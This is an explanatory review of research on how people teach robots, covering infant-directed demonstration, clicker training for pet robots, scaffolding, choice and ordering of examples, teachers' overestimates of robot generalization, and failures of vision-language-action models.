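Before and after the task, the program tended to select the cups more often in the demonstrations for infants, although neither difference quite reached statistical significance. Many parents had held still at these points to check that the infant was watching. Others had tapped the first cup on the tray, which made it stand out without changing its position. A robot that notices the cups at the start and end can compare the two arrangements and infer that the goal is to nest the cups.

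During the task, the program selected the parents' faces significantly more often in the demonstrations for infants than in those for adults. Parents often stopped to talk or smile just before or after a cup disappeared into another. These pauses could help a robot divide the task into subgoals. The program selected the cups no more often in the demonstrations for infants, but when it did, their color, brightness and edges contributed more to the result, and their movement less. This could help a robot learn which cup is which.

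The study shows that parents' behavior makes useful information more visible to a simple program, but no robot learned to stack cups from that behavior. Every parent taught the infant first and the spouse second, so some of the differences may come from practice or from being less careful the second time.

Even a robot that attended to all the right places would have to determine whether to copy the result or the movement. With the cups, only the final arrangement matters, but when someone sprinkles salt, the tilting and tapping matter more. Nagai and Rohlfing saw some differences in how parents demonstrated these two tasks, so motionese might provide a clue, but they had only begun to analyze those differences.

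Facial expressions are another difficulty. A smile may mark the end of a step, but the robot should not treat smiling as part of stacking cups. It would also have to recognize whether a social signal meant approval, a warning or something else, and saliency does not help with that. Nagai and Rohlfing suggest that a robot could use continuity in space and time to decide which information belongs to the task.

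A robot that relies on motionese also needs a teacher who uses it. The people who taught the pictured computer gave it few of the social signals that mark subgoals for an infant, and their ratio of moving to pausing did not clearly change. Teaching this way may suit many computers, but a robot built to learn from motionese would have lost useful information.

### Clicker training and robot pets

People train animals differently from how they demonstrate to infants, so pets need a separate comparison. In clicker training, the trainer makes a short, sharp sound with a small plastic device. *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) defines the click as coming immediately after the behavior the trainer wants and before a reward that already works, such as food.

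The timing matters because animals learn new behavior more slowly when its consequences are delayed. According to *How clicker training works* (Feng, 2016), laboratory studies have found that a signal during the delay can reduce this problem. Feng considers three explanations. The click may become rewarding in itself because food follows it, it may draw the animal's attention to the behavior, or it may bridge the gap until the food arrives.

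Trainers often combine the click with shaping, in which they reward closer and closer approximations to the final behavior. To teach a dog to turn in a circle, a trainer might click when it turns its head, then only when it takes a step to the side, and later only when it completes half a turn. She does not have to demonstrate the movement, which is useful when the learner's body is very different from hers.

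Engineers have borrowed these methods for robots. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot with built-in action sequences, each of which could begin only under certain conditions. Its program changed these sequences in response to well-timed rewards, and the robot learned several tasks from the same starting behaviors.

In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) developed a version of clicker training for pet robots and implemented it on an enhanced AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. They proposed it as a promising way to teach unusual behaviors and sequences of actions. Many of these are awkward to demonstrate, since a person cannot easily show a four-legged robot where to put its back legs.

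The method came from an analogy with animal training. The patent *Training of autonomous robots* compares teaching a robot a complex behavior, or getting it to attend to an object so that it can learn the object's name, to the problems animal trainers face. It also states that users enjoy a robot more if they can "tame" it. These are reasons to build a robot that people can train like a dog, but they don't show what people do when nobody has taught them the method.

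Clicker training is also a questionable standard for how people treat pets. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as a method of professional trainers, and many dog owners have never used a clicker. Someone who fails to shape a robot's behavior step by step may still be treating it as she treats her dog.

People's spontaneous behavior toward an animal-like robot is less orderly. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, participants spoke unscripted to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. They used intensely emotional voices, and what they said depended on how well the dinosaur had done before. They also began speaking before it had finished an action, whereas a clicker trainer clicks only after the behavior. The emotion in their voices would suit a dog or a baby, but without recordings of the same people teaching either, nobody can tell which, if any, they had in mind.

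People may not see a robot as doglike even when it is designed to behave like a dog. Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Human Mental Models of Robots through Explicitation Interviews*, showed people a video of a household robot and discussed three viewers' responses. The robot looked mechanical, but specialists in animal behavior had helped to model its greetings and attention-seeking on those of dogs. The interviewers did not mention dogs.

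One man, whose family had owned several dogs, said the robot acted "a bit like a dog" and compared it with his own dogs coming to the door. A woman without a dog described its camera, its wheels and the inconvenient angle at which its owner had to load it. The third participant, a computer scientist without a dog, described its camera and movements separately but also noticed which social responses were missing. The researchers chose these three to illustrate different reactions, so the interviews do not show how common each reaction is. Nobody in the study taught the robot, so it is also unknown whether the dog owner would have trained it like a dog.

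The comparison with pets mainly describes how some engineers would like people to teach robots. There is more evidence that people actually treat robots like children, though mostly in particular features of their movement, and more clearly when the robot responds. A stronger test of the pet comparison would have ordinary dog owners teach the same trick to their own dog and to a robot dog, without being told how to teach it.

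## How people break a robot's lesson into steps

A teacher decides what to teach first, what to leave out and when to step back. Adults who teach children often do this by scaffolding, which means making a task easier at first and withdrawing the support as the child improves. A father teaching his daughter to set the table might put out the plates and leave her only the forks. He slides the forks toward her and moves the sharp knives away, which simplifies the choice and directs her attention. Once she places the forks without looking up at him, he lets her do the plates too.

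Scaffolding also builds on familiar routines. When a parent and child look at a picture book, the parent points and asks what something is, the child answers, and the parent confirms or corrects it. After many repetitions, the child knows which part of the exchange contains the new word. Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues call such routines pragmatic frames, and argue that robots have used them in a much more restricted way than people do. A robot often has a single routine, which its designers fixed in advance and the teacher has to learn.

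Thomaz and Cakmak say that people intuitively use this kind of social teaching, and that the structure it provides also simplifies the machine's learning problem. How much it helps depends on what the machine can do with that structure.

### Which steps people spell out

Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007), in *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, had 12 people show a robot how to lay a table for one, in an apartment the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The researchers asked participants to move slowly, carry one object at a time, and show it to the robot before showing where it went. They also encouraged pointing. The study used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. Each time a participant put an object on the table, the operator made the robot say something like "I understand" or "OK".

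The paper describes four of the lessons, and only one teacher clearly followed the instructions. He named each object and gave its position relative to the others, as in "Put the knife on the right hand side of the plate on the table". Another said that the plate went "in the middle". A third said "The glass on the right hand side", without saying what it was to the right of. The least explicit teacher began with "Put the plate here" and then only named the objects.

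People normally talk to each other this way. Saunders and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not give more information than the exchange requires, and a person who has eaten at a table needs little more than "here". The robot also kept confirming that it understood, so the teachers had no reason to add anything. They may have overestimated the robot or simply believed its confirmations.

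In a second study by the same group, four teachers trained a tiny wheeled robot to keep its gripper arm up unless a light was shining on it. They moved the arm through a computer interface while the robot recorded its situation and the action. Afterwards, the robot would find the recorded situation most like its current one and repeat the action recorded with it. Of the four situations to cover, all four teachers covered the same two.

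| Arm | Light | What the robot should do | Taught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | On | Lower the arm | Yes |
| Down | Off | Raise the arm | Yes |
| Down | On | Keep the arm down | No |
| Up | Off | Keep the arm up | No |

When the teachers tested the robot by shining the light on it, it lowered its arm and immediately raised it again, over and over, for as long as the light stayed on. This surprised all of them. A person who learns to lower an arm when a light comes on will leave it there, so the teachers had skipped the steps in which nothing changes. Having the arm down with the light on differs in one respect from each of the two situations they had taught, so the lesson did not determine which action the robot would choose. Four teachers is a very small sample, but it is striking that they all left the same gaps.

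People fill gaps in a lesson when the learner reports them. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) asked ten people to teach a robot to build walls out of colored blocks on a simulated table. The participants knew that a researcher was playing the robot over a video call. The researcher followed a script in which the robot learned any word or spatial relation from a single example, and answered "I don't know right of" if an instruction contained that phrase before anyone had taught it.

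The participants broke the task into colors, shapes, positions such as "next to", and finally walls. They introduced concepts, extended them with more examples, tested the learner, corrected it and rephrased instructions that had failed. One built a blue wall and named it, then scattered the blocks and said "This is not a blue wall." Ramaraj and colleagues compare such tests with a parent asking a child to fold a towel or point to her head, but no children took part, so this is only an analogy. Ramaraj and colleagues also review a navigation study in which people gave robots direct orders for physical actions but discussed plans with other people, which suggests that how people divide up a task can depend on who is listening.

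The ten lessons ranged from 46 to 223 turns. A doctoral student in English literature began with examples of colors and shapes, tested the learner on them and only then taught it to build. A participant with a degree in computer engineering first demonstrated and narrated building a whole wall, and turned to single colors later. The researchers had told everyone that the learner knew nothing about the objects but could learn colors, shapes and relations, so it is unsurprising that people taught those concepts. The differences in order are more informative, because everyone had received the same instructions.

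### Moving objects nearer and farther

Teachers can also simplify a task by rearranging what is on the table. In *Spatial Scaffolding for Sociable Robot Learning*, Breazeal and Berlin (2008) began by studying this in 36 pairs of people who were not allowed to speak. The learner had to build a figure from 24 foam blocks in four colors and six shapes, but only the teacher knew the rule about which blocks to use. A sailboat could contain only red and blue blocks, and a truck had to contain every triangle and no squares.

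Some teachers sorted the blocks before the learner had started. Others waited for a mistake, pulled the wrong block away and replaced it with a right one. Breazeal and Berlin call this use of space "spatial scaffolding", and it was a reliable signal. When a teacher moved a block at least 20 cm closer to the learner, the rule favored that block in 83% of cases and excluded it in only 5%. Moves away from the learner showed the reverse pattern.

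The researchers wrote a program that used these percentages to estimate whether each color and each shape was good or bad. Suppose it starts with even odds and a teacher pushes a red triangle 25 cm toward the robot. The odds that red is good rise to about 17 to 1 (0.83 to 0.05), and so do the odds for triangles. If she then does the same with a red square, the odds for red are multiplied by the same factor, to roughly 280 to 1, while triangles stay at 17 to 1, so the program classifies the rule as one about color.

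Breazeal and Berlin tested the program on recordings of 30 of the pairs. It worked out the full sailboat rule in 21 cases, compared with 26 for the human learners, and the full truck rule in 14 cases, compared with 4. The truck result does not show that the program learned better than they did, because the people had to write down any rule they could think of, while the program was limited to rules about colors and shapes.

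In a live version, 18 people taught a humanoid robot both tasks with virtual blocks on a large touch screen, without knowing which signals the robot used. The robot finished 33 of the 36 figures without breaking the rule. When teachers moved a block 20 cm or more toward the robot, it was a good block 79% of the time and a bad one 3% of the time, nearly the same as when people taught other people. *Spatial Scaffolding Cues for Interactive Robot Learning* (Berlin, Breazeal and Chao, 2008) describes this version in more detail.

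This is good evidence that people arrange objects for a responsive robot much as they do for a human learner. But the human learners were adults who could follow written instructions, so the comparison does not show that people were treating the robot as a child. The ban on speech must also have made people move blocks more than they otherwise would. And a robot can finish a figure because its teacher keeps removing the wrong blocks, so success with the teacher present does not prove that it could finish alone. In one demonstration the teacher walked away, and the robot built a smiley face using only red and blue blocks.

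### Clear examples and borderline ones

A teacher also has to choose and order her examples, and two theories conflict on how she should do it. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labeled examples that rules out every other concept the learner is considering, and a teacher who wants to use that few has to choose borderline cases. In curriculum learning, she starts with easy cases and moves on to hard ones.

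Suppose a robot has to learn which mugs are too heavy for the upper shelf. Weight runs from 0 to 1, and the robot must locate the true limit, 0.6, to within 0.01. If it knows that the rule is a weight limit, it needs only two examples, a mug at 0.595 that may go on the shelf and one at 0.605 that may not, because the limit must lie between them.

Now suppose the teacher starts with the lightest and heaviest mugs, at 0 and 1, and then halves the gap with each new mug. Her next examples are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. After seven halvings the gap is 1/128, or about 0.008, so she needs nine mugs in all. If she picked mugs at random, the error would shrink only in proportion to one over the number of examples, according to *A Computational Teaching Theory*, so she would need on the order of a hundred mugs.

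In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people, mostly of student age, to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photo cards of objects along a ruler, with a building at one end and a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the backs. The participant then held up cards for the robot and told it which kind each object was, using as few cards as seemed necessary, about eight on average. Participants did not know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

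| Strategy | Order of the examples | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Clear cases of both kinds, then cases nearer the border | 14 (45%) |
| Linear | From one end of the scale toward the other | 14 (45%) |
| Positive-only | Graspable objects only | 3 (10%) |

Khan and colleagues sorted the lessons into strategies roughly. They mostly counted a lesson as extreme if its first two cards had different labels, and they moved two lessons into that group by hand. The starting points are firmer evidence. Twenty people began with the object they considered most graspable, six began with the least graspable, and nobody began near the border. Most of those the researchers asked about this said they wanted to start with clear examples.

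All three people who showed only graspable objects were in the group allowed to talk freely, and they had told the robot why it could grasp the objects. Khan and colleagues suspect that these people thought they had already stated the rule. This explanation is plausible, but three people are not much support for it. The researchers report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between the talking and non-talking groups, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.23.

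### Why extreme examples can be sensible

Khan and colleagues argue that clear cases are a good start for a learner that doesn't know which feature matters. A light mug and a heavy mug also differ in height, color and width, so rules about those features fit the two examples too. In their model, the learner picks at random from all the single-feature rules that fit. The more the mugs differ in weight, the larger the share of these rules that concern weight. Even an imprecise rule about weight is more accurate than a rule about color, which is right only half the time.

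The model puts the true limit at 0.5, one example at a above it and the other at b below it. The letter c stands for the differences between the two examples on all the irrelevant features, added together. The learner's expected error after the two examples is then:

expected error = [(0.5 − b)² + (a − 0.5)² + c] / [2 × (a − b + c)]

With nine irrelevant features, c averages 3, because two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. Two examples at the border give an expected error of 0.5, no better than guessing. Examples at 0 and 1 reduce it only to 3.5/8, or about 0.44. As the lesson goes on, fewer irrelevant features happen to fit all the labels, and the best examples move inward, reaching about 0.39 and 0.61 by the seventh and eighth examples. If there are no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the teacher should start at the border.

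This shows that a teacher can have good reason to begin with extremes, but not that people begin there for that reason. Khan and colleagues developed the model to explain what they had already seen, and it doesn't account for the 14 linear teachers. It assumes that the teachers, perhaps unconsciously, pictured a learner that notices many features, as a person does. Yet the researchers had deliberately given them the impression that the robot had studied the cards along the ruler, which would have shown it which scale to use. Khan and colleagues planned a better test, using objects that differ in only one way to see whether people then start at the border.

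### How far untrained teachers fall short

When several features matter at once, people have more trouble finding the best examples. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, asked 24 people to teach the humanoid robot Simon the concept "house", using paper shapes. A house was a pink triangle above a square. The sizes of both pieces and the color of the square didn't matter. Simon's program kept every rule that fitted the examples best, and a perfect teacher could reduce these to the right one in five steps:

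| Example | Is it a house? | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Large pink triangle above a large yellow square | Yes | 64 |
| Small pink triangle above a small orange square (everything irrelevant changed) | Yes | 8 |
| Small green triangle above a small orange square | No | 4 |
| Small pink circle above a small orange square | No | 2 |
| Small pink triangle above a small orange circle | No | 1 |

Of the 24 people, 22 correctly started with a house. But only two gave a second house that changed everything irrelevant at once, and only about a third of the counterexamples were as informative as they could have been. Many of the others changed several relevant features together, so Simon could not tell which change meant the example was no longer a house. Six people narrowed Simon's possible rules to the single right one, using nearly 11 examples on average. Another eight stopped with several rules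 left that together still classified every pair of shapes correctly. The remaining ten stopped while Simon was still making mistakes.

In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon, first without advice and then with it. Cakmak and Thomaz advised ten of them to use as few examples and questions as possible. This group's examples hardly improved, and some people stopped too early. The other ten received the five-step strategy in plain words. They needed about three examples and questions to get Simon classifying correctly, compared with about seven in the first group, but only one of them completed the lesson in five examples. Most managed the second house but made mistakes on the counterexamples, typically by changing the same feature again instead of moving on to the next.

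Without advice, people give reasonable positive examples but much less useful negative ones. The negative examples fall short for Simon's program, which can't infer that a house is more likely to depend on shape than on the size of its paper. Cakmak and Thomaz did not have the same people teach a child, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the habit comes from teaching children or from the difficulty of the task. They suggest that the person give the positive examples and the robot ask about the near misses.

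### When the order matters to the robot

Teaching simple tasks before complex ones helps when the program can carry over what it learned in the simple tasks. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to choose practice tasks for a virtual dog that had to learn the command "move the bag to the yellow room". The dog could practice in 16 simulated homes with different numbers of rooms and objects. A simulated trainer gave the feedback, so people decided only the choice and order of the tasks. After excluding careless entries, the researchers had 160 lesson plans from 80 workers.

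After practicing on these plans, the dog needed less feedback to learn the final command than without practice. When the trainer made no mistakes, the total feedback was lower even counting the practice. The program learned what words meant and reused them, so a dog that had learned "yellow room" in an easy task had less to learn in a hard one. The workers evidently understood this, since they favored tasks involving bags or yellow rooms. They also tended to add one complication at a time.

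Peng and colleagues also found that the workers' plans prepared the dog better for the final command than randomly chosen tasks did, but took more feedback in total. The experiment did not test the same tasks in a different order, so the benefit may have come more from choosing relevant tasks than from putting easy ones first. Scaffolding requires continuous adjustment, but the workers could redesign a plan only after watching the dog train on it, not during training. *Autonomous Task Sequencing for Customized Curriculum Design in Reinforcement Learning* says that designers likewise fix most curricula for machines ahead of time, regardless of the learner's progress.

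For other programs, the order makes no difference to the final result. Simon's program would learn the same rules from the five examples in any order, though the order affects how well it answers questions before it has seen them all. The small robot with the light stored what its teachers showed it, and its trouble came from the two situations they didn't show it. A behavior cloning program that shuffles all the recorded demonstrations before training discards the teacher's order.

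Ordering examples as one would for a child can hinder learning if the program updates after every example and needs a mixture of cases. Suppose a program estimates how often cups go on the upper shelf. It starts at 0.5 and moves 30% of the way toward the value of each new example, which is 1 for the upper shelf and 0 for the lower. A teacher shows it five cups of each kind, so the correct estimate is 0.5. If she alternates, starting with an upper-shelf cup, the estimate ends at 0.41. If she shows all the upper-shelf cups first, it rises to 0.92 and then falls to 0.15.

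Neural networks can have a more serious version of this problem. They use the same internal settings for many different cases, so a long run of similar examples can overwrite what they learned from earlier ones. The 14 linear teachers in the graspability experiment would have given a robot such runs, because they showed most or all of one kind of object before the other. The usual remedy is to store the examples and train on them in random order, which protects what the network learned earlier but removes any benefit of an easy-to-hard order.

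## Expecting a robot to generalize from a few examples

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot shows a house guest where the cups go by putting away one white mug. The guest will put the blue mug and the espresso cups in the same place without asking whether the rule covers only white things. He needs the example only to learn which shelf to use. He already knows what a cup is, so he knows that color makes no difference, and he knows from other kitchens that people store similar things together. He also assumes that she chose the upper shelf for a reason, so he can guess what she would want done with a cup that is too tall for it.

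A robot that clones behavior has only the recording to learn from. The owner can easily overlook this, because everyone she has taught before already had background knowledge. The four teachers who never showed the small wheeled robot what to do when nothing changed may have made the same mistake.

People also credit machines with knowledge the machines lack. Balali, Afflerbach and colleagues found in *Towards Improving User Expectations of Robots by Leveraging Their Experience* that users could reliably predict what everyday computer vision apps can do, but tended to assume the apps had human-level knowledge. The users also did not reliably connect the apps' abilities with similar robot tasks. Someone who thinks a robot knows what a cup is has less reason to show it many cups, though the study doesn't show that people expect a robot to learn from a few examples.

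### Teaching an assumed learner

A teacher chooses examples that would work on the learner she has in mind, and stops when she thinks that learner has mastered the task. If the real robot learns differently, the same examples leave it with a different level of skill:

overestimate = performance of the assumed learner − performance of the real learner

Both terms refer to performance after the same demonstrations. A negative result means that the robot can do more than she thinks.

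Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, build this idea into two measures of teaching:

efficacy = cases in the task that the robot can handle / all cases in the task

efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

In Sena and Howard's account, a teacher estimates what the robot can do from her prior beliefs and the attempts she has watched. If her estimate is too high, she stops teaching early and leaves "undemonstrated states", cases that she never showed and the robot can't handle. If it is too low, she gives demonstrations that add little to what the robot can already do. Sena and Howard call these demonstrations ambiguous, though "redundant" would be clearer. They treat incorrect demonstrations, such as picking up the wrong object, as a separate kind of failure.

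Suppose a robot must grasp a cup anywhere on a shelf 100 cm long, and each demonstration teaches it to grasp cups up to 10 cm to either side of the demonstrated position. The table compares three teachers who make different assumptions about that distance.

| Distance the teacher assumes | Where she demonstrates | Coverage she expects | Actual coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 25 and 75 cm | 100% | 40% | 20% |
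| 5 cm | 5, 15, 25 and so on to 95 cm | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 cm (correct) | 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 cm | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The first teacher stops after two demonstrations because she believes they cover the whole shelf. The robot can grasp a cup only between 15 and 35 cm and between 65 and 85 cm, so she overestimates its coverage by 60 percentage points. The second teacher ends up with a correct estimate, but she gives ten demonstrations when five would have been enough.

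The first teacher is as efficient as the one who got everything right. Each demonstration that doesn't overlap another adds the same 20 percentage points, so undemonstrated states don't lower efficiency here, although Sena and Howard say they do. A teacher can therefore have a high efficiency score despite stopping much too soon.

Testing the robot may not reveal her mistake either. If she puts the cup back at 25 and 75 cm, the robot will grasp it both times. She would have to try somewhere like 50 cm, but she has little reason to if she thinks her examples already cover that position.

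The example also assumes that the robot relies on the cup's position. If it has instead learned to rely on some other feature that all the demonstrations share, more similar demonstrations along the shelf won't correct this.

### What untrained teachers leave out

Sena and Howard asked 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning to teach a light robot arm to move through a small maze. Participants gripped the end of the arm and guided it from a 20 cm by 6 cm start zone past two obstacles to a goal. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in the start zone. Its program described the recorded movements relative to the start, the goal and the obstacles, and combined these descriptions to produce a path from a new starting point. The robot could not improve by practicing, so its performance depended heavily on which demonstrations people gave. They measured efficacy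 by having the robot generate paths from 140 points in the start zone.

Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, they got no feedback and gave as many demonstrations as they thought necessary. In another, after each demonstration, they saw a map with the robot's successful paths in green and its failed ones in red. In the third, they had the map and rules for working outward from the successful starting points toward the areas with the most failures.

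The median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the map, and 14% with the map and rules. Sena and Howard say the map improved efficiency by about 180%, but 13.4% is about 1.8 times 7.6%, an increase of roughly 76%. Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well. With the map, all of them got it close to full coverage.

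Most of the unguided participants thus acted like the teacher who assumes 25 cm. But the researchers inferred the participants' beliefs from when they stopped and did not ask them how far they expected the robot to generalize. Some may have stopped because they were tired of guiding the arm. The paper also doesn't mention varying the order of the conditions, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

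In the second experiment, which was closer to real work, Sena and Howard recruited 36 people at a horticultural production site to teach a larger robot arm to lift plants out of a tray with 100 positions and drop them into a bin. They knew plant sorting well, so any difficulty was more likely to come from the teaching than from the task. Each participant had three sessions of up to 15 minutes, and the robot started afresh each time. The four groups of nine differed in what they saw the robot do during the sessions.

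| What the robot attempted during the lesson | Mean efficiency | Undemonstrated states | Redundant demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 499 | 54 |
| The plant the teacher had just shown | 13.9% | 619 | 51 |
| Five test plants, in the corners and center of the tray | 23.5% | 827 | 6 |
| Plants the teacher chose to test | 15.3% | 485 | 39 |

The group that saw the five test plants had by far the highest efficiency and almost no redundant demonstrations, but it left the most plants uncovered. If the counts cover all 27 sessions in each group, as they appear to, this group's robots could not handle about 31 of the 100 plants at the end of an average session, compared with about 18 for the group without feedback. So the test plants helped people choose better demonstrations but did not lead to a more capable robot by the end of the session.

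The time limit may explain this. Each attempt took the robot about 25 seconds, so the five attempts after every demonstration took about two minutes. That left time for at most seven demonstrations in a session. Sena and Howard could not tell whether people ran out of time or stopped because they thought the robot was ready.

Letting people choose their own tests made little difference. Sena and Howard conclude that untrained users can't be expected to know how to test for generalization. Having the robot repeat the plant it had just seen didn't help with this either, but it may have helped people catch slips. That group never demonstrated the wrong plant, while each of the other groups did so three or four times.

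The group without feedback gave about two redundant demonstrations per session while leaving about 18 plants uncovered. A teacher can evidently repeat demonstrations in one part of the tray and neglect another part, so a single assumed distance, as in the shelf example, is too simple to describe what people believe.

### A robot with a different starting belief

A robot may also start with beliefs or features that its teacher doesn't expect, as in the simulations by Huang and colleagues. Their simulated teacher keeps a running estimate of the learner's beliefs and picks the example that should most improve the learner's performance.

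Their user studies used three bins surrounded by two rings of objects. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Suppose the robot is choosing between two rules for the outer ring, "nearest bin" and "same shape". It assumes the teacher picks the correct bin 90% of the time and each of the other two bins 5% of the time.

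The teacher puts an outer-ring object into the bin of the same shape, although another bin is nearer. This choice is 18 times as likely under the shape rule as under the nearest-bin rule (90% against 5%). If she thinks the robot started with even odds between the two rules, she will expect it to be about 95% sure of the shape rule after this one example. But if it started 99% sure of the nearest-bin rule, it will be only about 15% sure of the shape rule after this example, about 77% after a second such example and 98% after a third.

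If the robot cannot represent shape, the shape rule has a probability of zero from the start, and multiplying zero by 18 leaves it at zero. More examples could therefore help the simulated learners that started with a wrong belief, but not those that lacked a feature.

Huang and colleagues simulated two kinds of teacher that chose examples in this way. One assumed a single standard learner, while the other considered several possible learners but treated the standard one as ten times as likely as any other. When the learner showed which bin it expected the teacher to choose, the second kind of teacher quickly identified the learner and estimated its performance almost perfectly. This worked because the real learner was always among the ones it considered. A person who has never imagined a robot that can't represent shape would not have that advantage.

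The simulated teachers' overestimates partly result from the simulation's design, in which no learner was better than the teacher assumed. The simulations show how overly generous assumptions about a learner lead to overestimates, but not whether people's assumptions are usually too generous.

The user study's results are more mixed. The researchers recruited 87 people online and had each teach a virtual learner the two sorting rules, first without feedback and then with it. They asked participants to give as few examples as possible while making sure the learner learned the rules. In the feedback round, the learner moved to the bin where it expected the object to go before the object went into the right one. Participants then rated how well it had learned each rule. The researchers converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the learner's actual performance on the objects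 that rule covered.

Some participants taught a learner that started without a preference and could learn both rules. Feedback made their ratings more accurate and increased their confidence that it had learned, so they had probably underestimated it before. Others taught a learner that could not represent shape. Feedback made them less confident that it had learned the shape rule, which suggests they had overestimated it. They also gave more examples, apparently because they kept teaching until they realized it could not learn the rule.

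A third group taught a learner with a strong initial preference for the nearest bin. Feedback on the learner's mistakes improved their teaching. They showed it more objects from the outer ring, where it was going wrong, and it learned better.

Without feedback, the three learners looked the same, so whether people overestimated or underestimated a learner depended largely on which one they had. That makes it risky to conclude from experiments with one robot that people generally overestimate robots. The round without feedback always came first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already seen how the learner responded could have used that knowledge in the round without feedback.

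In a follow-up, 17 students taught the same lesson to a real robot, a PR2, which turned its head toward the bin it predicted. The robot started with the strong preference for the nearest bin. Nine students realized that its gaze showed its current estimate of the sorting rule. They gave more examples from the outer ring than they had without feedback, and the robot learned better.

The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to acknowledge the example. Their teaching did not improve, but they too found it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop. The gaze seems to have made them more confident without improving their understanding. The groups are very small, and Huang and colleagues treat these results as trends.

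### Robots that prompt varied examples

A robot can also influence which examples a person gives by changing its position. In *Shaping Imbalance into Balance*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2023) developed a way for a robot to do this during data collection. Unbalanced demonstrations can bias a policy toward the situations that occur most often, so their robot guided the interaction to bring the demonstrations closer to a chosen distribution. Policies trained on these demonstrations generalized significantly better than those trained on unguided demonstrations.

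Dallas and colleagues report that people in the guided condition, where the robot moved to a new position between trials, thought their demonstrations were more varied and considered variety more important than people whose robot stayed put. But in both conditions the robot's policy changed only once, after all the demonstrations were over, so these teachers had not seen the robot benefit from the variety.

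The teachers may have taken the robot's movements as a hint about what it needed. Or they may have noticed that their demonstrations had become more varied and decided afterwards that this was good. Either way, the result suggests that people's ideas about what a robot needs to see are easy to shift. It doesn't show whether they would vary their demonstrations for a robot that stayed still.

A later experiment by the same group comes closer to testing that. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants gave ten demonstrations they thought would help the robot most, taught it with guidance, and then gave another ten. Finally, they taught a similar task on which they had received no guidance. Hou (2025) reports in *Active Robot Learning from Demonstrations for Sub-Optimal Human Teaching* that the method improved people's teaching after the guidance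 ended and on the new task. This suggests they had learned something they could use without the robot's help.

A teacher can vary her demonstrations without spreading them evenly. Hou points out that a situation people find easy may be hard for a robot to generalize to, and vice versa. A self-driving car may need more examples of an oncoming vehicle than of an empty road, even though it meets the empty road more often. On the shelf, suppose the robot generalizes 10 cm to either side of each demonstration in the left half but only 5 cm in the right half, where clutter makes grasping harder. Demonstrations at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 cm would then cover only 75% of the shelf. The teacher should put more of them on the right, but she can know this only if she can tell which half is harder for the robot.

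Showing teachers where the robot behaves unexpectedly can also change where they demonstrate. In *Guide Me through the Unexpected* (2025), people who saw this information moved their demonstrations from places where the robot failed to places where its behavior differed most from what they expected. In a follow-up simulation, diverse, widespread demonstrations significantly affected how well the robot learned.

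### Robots built on large pretrained models

The robots described so far learned most of what they knew about a task from one teacher. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into a robot's movements. It has already trained on a wide range of data before anyone teaches it a household's preferences. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that such models can draw on the broad generalization of models trained on images and text to become "generalist" robots. If such a model can grasp a cup 25 cm from where the teacher demonstrated, the optimistic teacher at the shelf is right to stop after two demonstrations.

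These models still fail, often in ways that would be odd in a person. Fang and colleagues found that a model can perceive a scene correctly without acting precisely in it. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision–Language–Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists grasps that narrowly miss, objects released too early, and gradual drift during long tasks. Even changes in position can cause failures. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 120 of the first 400 attempts failed when researchers moved objects by up to 12 or 13 cm and rotated them by up to 45 degrees.

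Following instructions is a separate difficulty. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines policies that keep going for the original object after the instruction changes to name a different one. The researchers could still identify the new target from the model's internal activity, so the policies had not simply ignored the words. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) gives an example from a simulated video in which a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl approaches a banana instead. A person who knew the word "brush" would be unlikely to make this mistake.

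The closest study of how well people predict such robots is *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, by Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026). They analyzed answers from 101 people on 16 household tasks that real robots had attempted, such as putting a carrot on a plate. For each task, participants saw a picture of the robot before it started and, in varying combinations, up to four pieces of information: the robot's success rate on the task, a likely failure, and the same two facts about a similar task. They rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing.

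Of the four pieces of information, only the success rate on the task itself significantly improved people's predictions. Those who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have done slightly better, because the robots succeeded at about 66% of their attempts on average. Predicting success whenever the stated rate was above one half would have been right about 76% of the time. However, the researchers had not asked for yes-or-no predictions, and they counted any answer short of agreement, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. This may make people look worse at predicting than they were.

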